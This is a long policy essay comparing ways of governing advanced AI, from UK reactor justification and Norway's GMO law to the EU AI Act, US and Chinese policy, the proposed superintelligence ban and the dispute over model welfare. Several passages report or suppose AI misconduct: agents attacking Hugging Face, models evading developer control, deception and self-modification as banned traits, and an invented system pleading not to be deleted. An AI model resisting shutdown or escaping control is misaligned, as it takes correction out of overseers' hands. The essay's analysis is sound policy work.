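Suppose a manufacturer puts a speck of radioactive paint on a toy, which gives each child a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer. A safety standard might allow it, since children face much larger risks every day. But the toy fails justification, because ordinary paint would please them just as much. International standards rule out radioactive toys and jewellery, and X-raying people for art or publicity. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging* lists such practices and advises governments on harder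 cases, such as scanning passengers at airports.

In the United Kingdom, a new type of nuclear reactor must pass the justification test before anyone can deploy it. Defra, the environment department, describes it as a high-level assessment of whether a type of practice gives "an overall benefit to society". World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* reports that the Nuclear Industry Association applied in July 2024 for a decision on a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. Defra consulted the public, and the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, approved the design in March 2026. Truman's *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* says the decision found that the benefits outweighed the potential harm to health, safety and the environment. Hansard's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that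 the government mentioned energy security, lower carbon emissions and jobs when it brought the necessary regulations to the House of Lords in July.

Safety therefore counts at this stage, but only in outline. Other regulators examine the design in detail, without reopening the question of whether the country wants the reactor. Anyone can rely on the approval, because it covers a type of reactor rather than a particular company's project.

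British ministers have reached consistent results with the test. World Nuclear News' *UK justification decision sought for Rolls-Royce SMR* lists three larger reactors for which the association had applied earlier, and ministers approved those too. But successive governments wanted nuclear power, so the record doesn't show how ministers would apply the test to a technology they disliked. Germany accepts the same principle of justification and closed its last reactors in 2023. Governments also disagreed about X-ray body scanners, which American airports were using in 2011 when the European Union (EU) left them off its list of permitted screening methods. Officials in different countries can follow the same procedure and still disagree, because the procedure doesn't specify how much a benefit is worth.

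### Norway's purple carnations

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 goes further. Its purpose clause requires people to make and use genetically modified organisms in an ethical and socially acceptable way, in keeping with sustainable development and without harming health or the environment. When officials decide whether to allow the release of an organism, they must give considerable weight to whether it would benefit society and promote sustainable development, so they can refuse one they consider harmless.

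"Benefit to society" could mean almost anything, so Norwegian regulations break it into questions:

- Is there a need or demand for the product?
- Would it help to solve a social problem?
- Is it significantly better than similar products already on the market?
- Are there better ways to solve the same problem?

The last question is close to the one that Transpolitica raised about AGI and narrower technologies.

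Norway has approved the import of carnations genetically engineered to be purple, but it has approved no genetically modified food. These decisions make sense if officials demand more benefit as the risk rises. A purple carnation offers little benefit, but that is enough to justify importing it because a cut flower is very unlikely to spread its genes. Rapeseed that tolerates weedkiller might cross with wild relatives, and Norwegians can already buy the ordinary kind.

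They also make sense if Norwegians dislike modified food and don't mind modified flowers. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, and this is a weakness of any broad test of social benefit. The list of questions helps, because officials must answer each one and critics can check whether they answered similarly last time.

### Cloning and the vote of 2005

Justification and the Norwegian Act require officials to weigh benefits case by case, but governments tried to settle the question of human cloning with a general ban. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted a protocol against cloning people, which opened for signature in January 1998. Article 1 prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead.

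The protocol's preamble mentions medical, psychological and social difficulties, but its main objection is that deliberately creating genetically identical people treats them as instruments, which violates human dignity. Cloning a person would break the rule even if it were perfectly safe. The protocol clearly takes a position on whether a technology is desirable, and countries that ratified it could apply it consistently because a laboratory can check whether two people are genetically identical.

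The protocol was less clear about when a human being begins. The Netherlands declared that it would read "human being" as someone who has been born, which left room for research on cloned embryos. The United Nations later split over whether to ban such research. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. But the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research, while Britain, China and others wanted to leave that decision to each country.

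Governments failed to agree on a treaty on human cloning. On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The 84 were a majority of the 155 countries that took part but less than half of the UN's 191 members. The declaration asked countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that saw nothing undignified in embryo research could read this wording as permitting such research, and Britain said that the declaration wouldn't change its policy.

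Governments nearly all agreed about the worst outcome, but they didn't produce a treaty because they disagreed about what else the ban should cover. A treaty against superintelligence could fail in the same way. Many governments might agree not to build a machine that nobody can control, but disagree about whether to forbid the research that leads up to it.

### Judging something with no single use

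Officials can estimate what a small reactor or a purple carnation is worth because they know people will use the reactor for electricity and the carnation for decoration. AGI is general by definition, so its benefits depend on uses that nobody has chosen yet. Gebru and Torres's complaint about unscoped systems applies here too, because an official can't compare a system with its alternatives without knowing what the system is for.

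Officials could judge each use separately. A diagnostic system such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO could probably pass a justification test, since researchers can compare its rate of correct diagnoses with doctors'. But this would again raise the question of how to judge the underlying general model, which also helps people write software and find security holes. Or a minister could judge AGI as a class, as Reynolds judged the reactor. The minister would then have to weigh a possible cure for ageing against a possible loss of human control, and estimates of either from the two people best able to make them might differ by a factor of a hundred.

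Even so, under the British procedure, a company that wanted to build AGI would have to argue publicly that society would be better off with it, and a named minister would have to publish reasons for agreeing. Developers currently need no such approval in the United States or Europe.

### "Human-centric" law in Europe

An AI law can take a position through its stated aim, what it funds or what it permits. The EU's AI Act of 2024 states a humanist aim. Its purposes under Article 1 are to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. A recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without imposing duties, adds that AI should be a tool for people and increase human well-being.

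The Act's binding rules are narrower. They forbid certain uses of AI, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. They require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them for human oversight. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

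None of this forbids AGI, and the Act never mentions it. A company that built AGI, tested it thoroughly and reported its incidents could sell it in Europe, even if the system went on to replace most workers. The Act's humanist aim shapes its rules on how people use AI, but the rules don't address whether machines should surpass people. Public funding also encourages the development of more advanced AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training the most advanced models.

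### American strategy since 2025

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so its position comes mostly from presidential orders and speeches. *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025) collects much of the wording. In a January 2025 order, President Trump named innovation, global competitiveness and "human flourishing" as the priorities of AI policy. In Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance promised that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". In its AI Action Plan, published that summer, the White House also promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by complementing their work.

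Trump has since described the goal differently. At the United Nations in September 2026, he told other leaders that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China by a lot. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he prefers the word "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The goal of winning superintelligence is hard to reconcile with Vance's promise, because a superintelligence could replace most people at work, and whether it did would depend on employers.

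The Trump administration has mostly tried to keep AI free of restrictions. Gizmodo reported that an order in December 2025 aimed to limit state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that an order in June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Trump later announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar. The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market that June were an exception, but they concerned who could use the models, not whether the models should exist.

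American policy therefore takes a position in favour of very advanced AI, mainly because of competition with China. This position isn't transhumanist, since officials can want superintelligence before China has it without believing that people should live for centuries.

### China's two commitments

Chinese officials have supported AGI more openly than European ones. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, called for attention both to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing its risks. A month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote it, including help with computing power, training data and research on new routes to general intelligence. The city already had an institute devoted to the subject, founded in 2020. (The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so a subsidy for ordinary language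 models may look like a subsidy for AGI in translation.)

China's national policy also has a humanist side. Ethical norms that a government committee issued in 2021 say that people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and stop a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, repeats the phrase about human control. But the norms are guidance, and the binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, largely concern content. Those rules require many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public, and exempt research that a company keeps to itself.

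The two commitments are compatible if AGI can remain a tool, as Suleyman hopes humanist superintelligence will. If it can't, officials will have to choose between them, and the documents don't specify which takes priority. They also don't specify which humans "human control" refers to. A system that obeyed the Communist Party perfectly would be under human control but could still dominate everyone else in Sparrow's sense.

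### Laws about harm in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closest to the neutral position. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Neutralists, humanists and transhumanists can all want to avoid harm on this scale. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and must follow their own plans.

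The version of the New York law that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version follows California's disclosure model instead. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The dropped prohibition would have let the state block a dangerous AGI, but it wouldn't have been a position on whether AGI is desirable, since a safe one would have been allowed.

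| | Stated aim | Public money | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human-centric, trustworthy AI | Separate EU funding for computing centres | Some uses banned, no limit on capability |
| US federal policy | Lead in AI, promote human flourishing | Federal AI research | Voluntary testing, no general limit on capability |
| Chinese policy | Lead in AI, keep it under human control | Local support for general AI | Review before many public releases, no limit on capability |
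| SB 53 | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Plans for a public computing cluster | Disclosure and reporting, no limit on capability |
| RAISE Act | Transparency about catastrophic risk | None for building AI | Disclosure and reporting, no limit on capability |

These rules differ much more in their aims than in what they permit. None of them prohibits a company from building AGI safely.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

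Sanders and Casar's bill would end that freedom. It would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause other advanced AI.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Overthrowing the federal government counts as disempowerment. The sponsors' earlier summary also covered systems that only matched human performance, and any system that someone could easily modify to match or exceed it.

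By the time a system meets the definition, it might be too late to stop it. The bill would therefore also forbid anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying its own functions.

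Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply immediately to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU starts asking companies for evaluations at the same threshold, and the threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public.

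Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning they could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

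As of December 2026, the bill, S. 5493, is still in a Senate committee and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again. In November, Casar called for a smaller version, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract some Republicans. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but also wanted a more measured approach. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) describes a similar proposal in Britain from the MP Alex Sobel, who has the support of the campaign group Control AI.

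### Is the ban about safety or desirability?

Most of the sponsors' reasons concern danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites July's attack by OpenAI's agents and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says they have done nothing meaningful to keep those promises. Sanders also argues on democratic grounds that a few rich men shouldn't decide the future of humanity.

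But the first half of the definition would outlaw any machine that outperformed people across most domains, even if its makers could prove that it was safe and would always obey. Unlike the prohibition in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, this one has no conditions for lifting it, so it would last unless Congress repealed it. The bill would enact a humanist position on superintelligence, although its justification is mainly safety. A sponsor who cared only about danger could keep the second half of the definition and make the first half conditional.

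The first half would also be hard to apply. Suppose an expert tells a court that mental work has ten domains, and an AI system beats people at six of them. The system exceeds human performance in most domains, so it is illegal. A second expert splits each of the other four domains into two, because teaching a child and calming a frightened patient take different skills. The system now wins in only 6 of 14 domains, so it is legal. Nuclear weapons don't raise this problem because inspectors can look for particular materials, and the cloning protocol avoids it because genetic identity doesn't depend on how an expert draws up a list.

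Reason's sharper complaint is that the precursor clause may forbid AI that companies already use. The sponsors say in their own press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is the first forbidden trait. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. A lawyer could argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a manager could go to prison without intending to build anything forbidden.

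These are serious faults, though a better draft could correct some of them. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A revised clause might name the research tasks it covers and set the share of them that AI may do without human approval. Defenders of the bill could fairly answer that any threshold low enough to give warning will catch some systems that would never have become dangerous, but they would have to say how many useful systems they were willing to lose.

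### ITIF's objection

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, objected to the bill on the day its sponsors announced it, before they had released the text. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower prices because of largely speculative risks. He also argued that it would give China a lead, because China wouldn't stop. ITIF wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

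The objection about lost benefits is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban. Casar says that the bill wouldn't stop all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But a pause at 10^25 operations would stop work on new versions of the general models that medical systems such as MAI-DxO use, and it might last for years if the new department were slow to hire. A ban on machines that surpass people at most things would sacrifice fewer benefits if narrower systems can cure the same diseases. Suleyman and Bostrom disagree about whether they can.

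Castro claims that the worst risks are speculative. This is right about extinction, which nobody can observe in advance, but less convincing about loss of control, since the attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months before. Raus, who also opposes a ban, answers that hacking is already a crime and that the government should enforce existing law. That works when there is someone to punish and enough left to compensate, a limit Ball pointed out in liability.

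The sponsors' hardest problem is China. Their bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would begin immediately, whatever China did. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry have objected to this, and replies that no other industry sets its own safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry about a rival. A pause that began when China accepted inspections would address it better, but would let Beijing decide when the pause started.

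ITIF's alternative isn't neutral either. Castro says America "should lead in advanced AI, not ban it". He considers advanced AI worth having and wants the government to act on that judgement.

### A question in the findings

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Its findings quote a 2023 open letter in which more than a thousand signatories asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories said such decisions must not be left to unelected technology leaders.

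The bill itself doesn't answer the question. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to:

1. require federal approval of AI products before release;
2. prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates;
3. stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, let communities reject them, require union jobs and forbid subsidies.

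Approval requires that products not threaten "the future of humanity", which a regulator might interpret as forbidding machines that replace us or, equally, only machines that kill us. A company could also keep training more capable models in its existing data centres. The moratorium would therefore slow AGI without settling whether it is wanted, and a future Congress could satisfy every condition without discussing nonhuman minds.

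Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is more cautious. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate the possibility of superintelligence and draw up options for preventing or managing it. Congress would have better evidence but would still have to decide how to use it.

### Does a declared vision change what a law does?

Matt Blaszczyk, a legal researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks humanist language is often empty. He observes that politicians and companies with opposite aims use it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, mentioned "human flourishing" 17 times in one conversation. OpenAI asked the government for looser copyright rules in the name of freedom, and the Motion Picture Association asked for stricter ones in the name of human creativity.

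Blaszczyk calls one version of this "nominal legal humanism", which means placing the human being at the centre of a law without following through. His best example is copyright. American judges say that human authors are at the heart of copyright law. But the law still protects some works that people make with AI, and publishers often collect the money that readers imagine goes to authors. The reassuring language makes reform seem less urgent. (Critical posthumanists object to putting human beings at the centre at all, whereas Blaszczyk objects that legislators say they have done it when they haven't.)

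He makes a similar complaint about Europe. The AI Act has gaps and relies partly on voluntary pledges, and the human oversight it requires may be a formality, as Krištofík also warned. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that could have given injured people more certainty.

In *Between Principle and Practice* (2026), Mesarčík and Slosiarová tested the AI Act more systematically, against five principles of digital humanism, the movement behind the Vienna Manifesto. The principles are that technology and humanity develop together, that technology should protect people and the environment, that it should strengthen democracy, that people can reshape it, and that humans and machines are fundamentally different. They found that the Act reflects some of these principles, for example in its attention to fundamental rights, but fulfils the broader vision "only partially".

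Saying that these laws only partly fulfil a philosophical movement's aims is a milder criticism than calling them empty. A law about product safety and rights could hardly deliver everything such a movement wants, and a transhumanist might prefer that it didn't. Blaszczyk concedes that if these laws achieved nothing, lobbyists wouldn't be working so hard to weaken them.

We can test whether a vision matters by imagining it deleted. If the EU removed "human-centric" from Article 1, companies would still have to follow the rules on manipulation, human oversight and incident reports. The phrase could influence a close case, because European courts interpret laws in light of their purposes, but it wouldn't give a judge grounds to ban an AGI that met every requirement. If the White House deleted its promise that AI will complement workers, no employer's duties would change, so Blaszczyk's criticism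 is fair in that case.

If Norway deleted "benefit to society" from the section on approvals, however, officials would lose a reason to refuse a safe but useless plant. The words matter because applicants need permission and officials must judge their applications by them. European legislators could give "human-centric" the same effect by requiring developers to show, before they train a more capable model, that it would keep people in charge and leave them better off. They would then have to decide whether a machine that cured dementia but made most jobs pointless met that requirement.

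## How each view changes policy priorities

A stated vision matters most when officials have to use it to make a decision, as Norwegian officials do when they ask whether a genetically modified plant would benefit society. Anyone regulating advanced AI would face at least six such decisions: how fast to develop it, whether to prefer general systems or narrow tools, whether to protect human jobs and public offices, whether to support life extension and enhancement, what standing AI systems should have, and what counts as success.

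### Six decisions

| Decision | Humanist | Transhumanist | Neutral (all inference) | Without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stop short of superintelligence, at least until it is safe and wanted | Reach AGI quickly, then pause before general use; some would wait much longer | As fast as developers can go without endangering others | No target for AGI, rules for each use |
| General or narrow | Narrow tools with limited autonomy | General systems, unless narrow ones can cure ageing soon enough | Developers choose, within safety rules | Specialised systems that support people |
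| Jobs and offices | Protect worthwhile work and keep people in decision-making roles | Let machines take over work and share the proceeds (inference) | Support people who lose income, but favour no kind of work | Favour technology that creates new tasks for people |
| Life extension and enhancement | Welcome cures, but don't treat every limit as a defect | Fund both generously (inference) | Fund what people of most outlooks want, such as cures | Judge each treatment as medicine (inference) |
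| Personhood and welfare of AI | No legal persons, and no AI that deserves to be one | Concern for artificial minds that can feel | Prevent suffering, but don't rule on equal status | Hold people and companies responsible, whatever the machine is (inference) |
| Success | People are in charge and have worthwhile things to do | People live longer, with fewer limits on body and mind | People can live by their own values | Progress on specific problems, with fewer people harmed |

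The neutral column applies Patten's and Basl's principles to decisions about AGI, which neither was writing about. In the other columns, "inference" marks a cell based on a position's premises rather than on a statement by someone who holds that position.

The labels are least useful for predicting how fast someone wants to develop AGI, since transhumanists such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about it. They also don't help much in predicting whether someone would choose general or narrow systems, since that choice depends largely on how much narrow systems can do.

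The positions differ more reliably about jobs and public offices. Suppose AI could take over the work of every court clerk and most judges. A transhumanist would mainly ask whether the judgments improved and whether the clerks had enough to live on. A humanist might object even if both were true, because citizens would live under decisions that no person had made. A neutralist could protect the office of judge, since people of every outlook need someone to answer for a verdict. But a neutralist couldn't protect the clerks' jobs merely on the grounds that clerical work is good for people. Siddarth and colleagues would look for software that let the clerks do something new, such as helping people who can't afford a lawyer.

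Supporters of the four views divide at a different point on enhancement. All of them could support an implant that restored the memory of someone with dementia. If the same implant gave a healthy student twice the normal memory, a transhumanist would still want to fund it. A humanist would ask what the student was trying to escape, and a neutralist would ask how it benefited other taxpayers.

Officials who define success differently will interpret the same statistics differently. Suppose that by 2060 life expectancy has reached 110 and only one adult in five has a job. A transhumanist minister could present both figures as achievements. A humanist minister would want to know how the adults without jobs spent their time and who was running the country.

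### How a picture of the future narrows the options

Officials hear from groups that each describe one future and one way to deal with it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three such groups by closely reading one text from each. They asked what kind of future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much of it people can still change.

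- *The Problem* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, and calls for international coordination and an "off switch" that would let governments halt development.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, holds that "everything good is downstream of growth". Andreessen relies on markets and entrepreneurs and regards most regulators as obstacles.
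- *Research Philosophy* comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR wants the needs of communities to guide research and wants researchers to pay the people who take part. It considers refusing to build a harmful system a legitimate choice.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each text proposes. This leaves readers with few policies to consider. Someone who accepts MIRI's picture will probably spend little time on complaints procedures for people wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, and someone who accepts Andreessen's will see little point in any restraint.

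Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in law. The EU's AI Act assigns uses to risk categories in advance, although a supposedly low-risk system may do harm in an unexpected setting. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which treats computing power as a measure of danger. They would prefer governments to record what AI systems actually do, try policies on a small scale, revise them, and make it easier for injured people to get redress.

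The study is a useful guide to three texts but weak evidence about policy. One text can't represent a movement, and people tend to take more absolute positions in manifestos than in committee meetings. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. None of the texts argues for neutrality or makes the religious or Aristotelian case for humanism, so the study covers only part of the table above.

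Calling all three deterministic also goes too far. A doctor who warns that the patient will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, and DAIR explicitly says that people can reshape or reject technology.

The alternative that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend also needs an idea of success. A pilot project may show that a system doubled a firm's output and halved its staff, but officials still have to decide whether to expand it. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that the public can work out its aims by discussing real results as they come in. That is sensible when mistakes are reversible, but they acknowledge that people who lost control of a powerful AI might not get a second chance, and they leave open how far their approach suits that danger.

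### A ban on cruelty to chatbots

The sharpest disagreement in the table is over what people owe to AI systems, which involves the separate matters of legal personhood and welfare. Legal personhood lets something own property or sue, and companies have it although they feel nothing. Welfare matters only if a system can be better or worse off, as a mouse can even though it is not a legal person.

In October 2026 Anthropic became concerned enough about the welfare of its models to address it in its rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules, effective 12 November, on abusive behaviour toward the models. The rules prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*.

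The ban covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. People may still swear at Claude over a broken program, write a torture scene with it or test it for research. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic will enforce the ban mainly by ending conversations and hasn't published a full definition of abuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets the company warn users, limit their access or cut them off.

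The announcement followed a public experiment in tormenting chatbots. According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), researchers had found what they called a "pain axis" inside AI models, and someone then built an "AI torture chamber" in which models produced desperate pleas. Anthropic didn't mention the project. The pleas are poor evidence of suffering, because models learn to write from text in which people describe their pain.

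Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude suffers. When it first let some models end abusive conversations, in August 2025, it said it was highly uncertain about their moral status and was looking for precautions with few drawbacks in case they had any welfare to protect. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of suffering, multiplied by the amount of suffering the precaution would prevent, outweighs its drawbacks. Hardly anyone loses anything when a company forbids pointless cruelty, so even a small probability of suffering justifies the rule. The same reasoning gives much less support to a right to refuse shutdown, because people could lose control of the system.

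### Suleyman's reply

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had attacked Anthropic's approach three weeks before the ban. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, objects to Claude's "constitution", a document that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude's values. It describes the question of Claude's moral status as "live enough to warrant caution". He makes three main objections:

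1. *The reasoning is circular.* Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls its moral status uncertain. Claude then expresses uncertainty about its moral status, which is evidence only of the training.
2. *The training makes Claude seem human.* Anthropic encourages it to use its own judgement and be curious about its existence, so it comes across as a colleague or friend with wishes of its own.
3. *Consciousness is probably biological.* It seems to have evolved to help living bodies stay alive, and a language model has no body to keep alive.

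Suleyman worries most about control. He argues that people already face an immense challenge in controlling AI more capable than they are, and that controlling AI that also believes it has rights may be impossible. After the ban, an interviewer asked whether Microsoft would protect its models in a similar way. "No. Not while I'm around," he answered, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". Claude's constitution allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector, and Suleyman thinks telling a model it may need to resist its makers is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

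He is right about circularity, but the same objection applies to Microsoft. In its draft code of conduct, Microsoft states that its models "are not conscious" and should not claim feelings, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. A model trained on that code would deny having feelings whether or not it had any. Microsoft also concedes that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Both companies are therefore making policy under uncertainty, and "probably biological" is too weak a reason to reject a precaution that has almost no downside.

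The argument about control is stronger, because it would hold even if AI were conscious. But it applies to what a company teaches its models, not to what it forbids its customers to do. Anthropic could remove every passage about welfare from Claude's training and still close the accounts of people who torment it. (Later models might learn about the ban anyway, since they train on public text.)

Suleyman also asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had thought their rights were under attack. The real agents showed no sign of believing this, so we can't learn from the incident whether the belief would have made them more dangerous. It might even have the opposite effect, if a model that expected decent treatment saw less reason to resist its makers. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in the passages on welfare, then comparing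 how often each resisted shutdown.

Other critics object to Anthropic's priorities. Engadget quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who complained that technology companies will moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. A company can do both, but the complaint is fair when a company moderates only violence against AI.

### AI that would deserve personhood

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* addresses the problem with a clause against designing AI that deserves personhood. Suleyman signed the Declaration, but his own remedy may not satisfy this clause. In 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, he called for AI that minimises "markers of consciousness", such as claims to feel shame or jealousy. A developer can train a model not to make such claims without knowing whether they are true. If a design did produce a mind with interests of its own, this training would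 only make the violation harder to detect. Nobody yet knows which designs give a system interests, so companies cannot be confident that they are following the clause.

The clause would also not cover systems that can suffer but have no claim to be persons. A company could build a system that can suffer as a mouse does without breaching the clause, but a humanist who opposes cruelty to animals would still have reason to object to cruelty towards it.

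### What each regulator would fund

A humanist and a transhumanist regulator would both have reasons to fund research on machine consciousness, but they would use the results differently. If scientists discovered that a certain kind of long-term memory made an AI system able to suffer, the humanist would fund ways to get the same performance without that memory. The transhumanist might fund ways to give such a system a good life, because she sees artificial minds as possible companions or descendants.

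A transhumanist who hopes to upload her mind to a computer would also have a more personal interest in the answer. If only living things can be conscious, as Suleyman thinks likely, the uploaded mind would not experience anything.

The humanist would probably spend the remaining money on research into how AI affects people and how to control it. In *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is 'Dangerous'* (Jackson, 2025), Suleyman predicts that belief in conscious AI will worsen delusions and dependence. Researchers can study these effects in users without knowing what a machine feels. The humanist would also want reliable ways to interrupt and correct an AI system. The transhumanist would need those too while AI was dangerous, but she would be more interested in whether people could eventually relax their control safely.

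These budgets are inferences from the two positions, and they overlap. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reports that Suleyman wants researchers to assess questions about an AI's inner life separately from its training and publish the results for public review. A transhumanist could agree, since she also needs evidence that isn't distorted by the training.

### Where the four agree

Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about welfare but forbid many of the same uses. Under Microsoft's draft code, neither customers nor users can override the limits on help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation and mass surveillance of civilians, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Anthropic says its own update draws on misuse it has seen in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations.

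People can support these limits without taking a view on AGI. A program that could design a deadly virus might be useless for anything else, so the limits would be worth having even if AGI proved impossible. The virus would kill people regardless of their views on transcending human biology, so transhumanists who hope to live for centuries also have reason to support the limits.

All four positions also give people reason to oppose unaccountable concentrations of power. Whoever held uncontested power could impose one vision on everyone else, and no group can be sure that the vision would be its own. The Declaration opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts of AI companies, and those companies' undue influence over their own regulation. Goertzel and the AI Now Institute share this worry, although he wants AGI soon and the institute distrusts talk of it. A company might gain such power from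 a collection of narrow systems, so this agreement doesn't depend on AGI either.

People who agree on both aims may still disagree about how to reach them. Open development spreads power but gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Limiting a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, makes misuse less likely but gives the company more power over everyone else. Independent inspectors could reduce both dangers if they answered to neither the company nor a single ministry. Andreessen would probably reject such inspectors, since he wants far less oversight of any kind.

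Agreement about off-switches may be temporary. Microsoft's draft code requires its models to respect every attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and most transhumanists have good reason to want the same while AI is unreliable. But if evidence grew that a system was conscious, some transhumanists would want a justification before anyone shut it down permanently.

### An invented licence application

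The following case and its numbers are invented. A company in a country of 60 million people applies for a licence to deploy a general AI system. The system would help scientists develop a drug that slows ageing and prevents 100,000 deaths a year. It would also replace 5 million of the country's 30 million workers. During tests, it sometimes generated messages pleading with its operators not to delete it.

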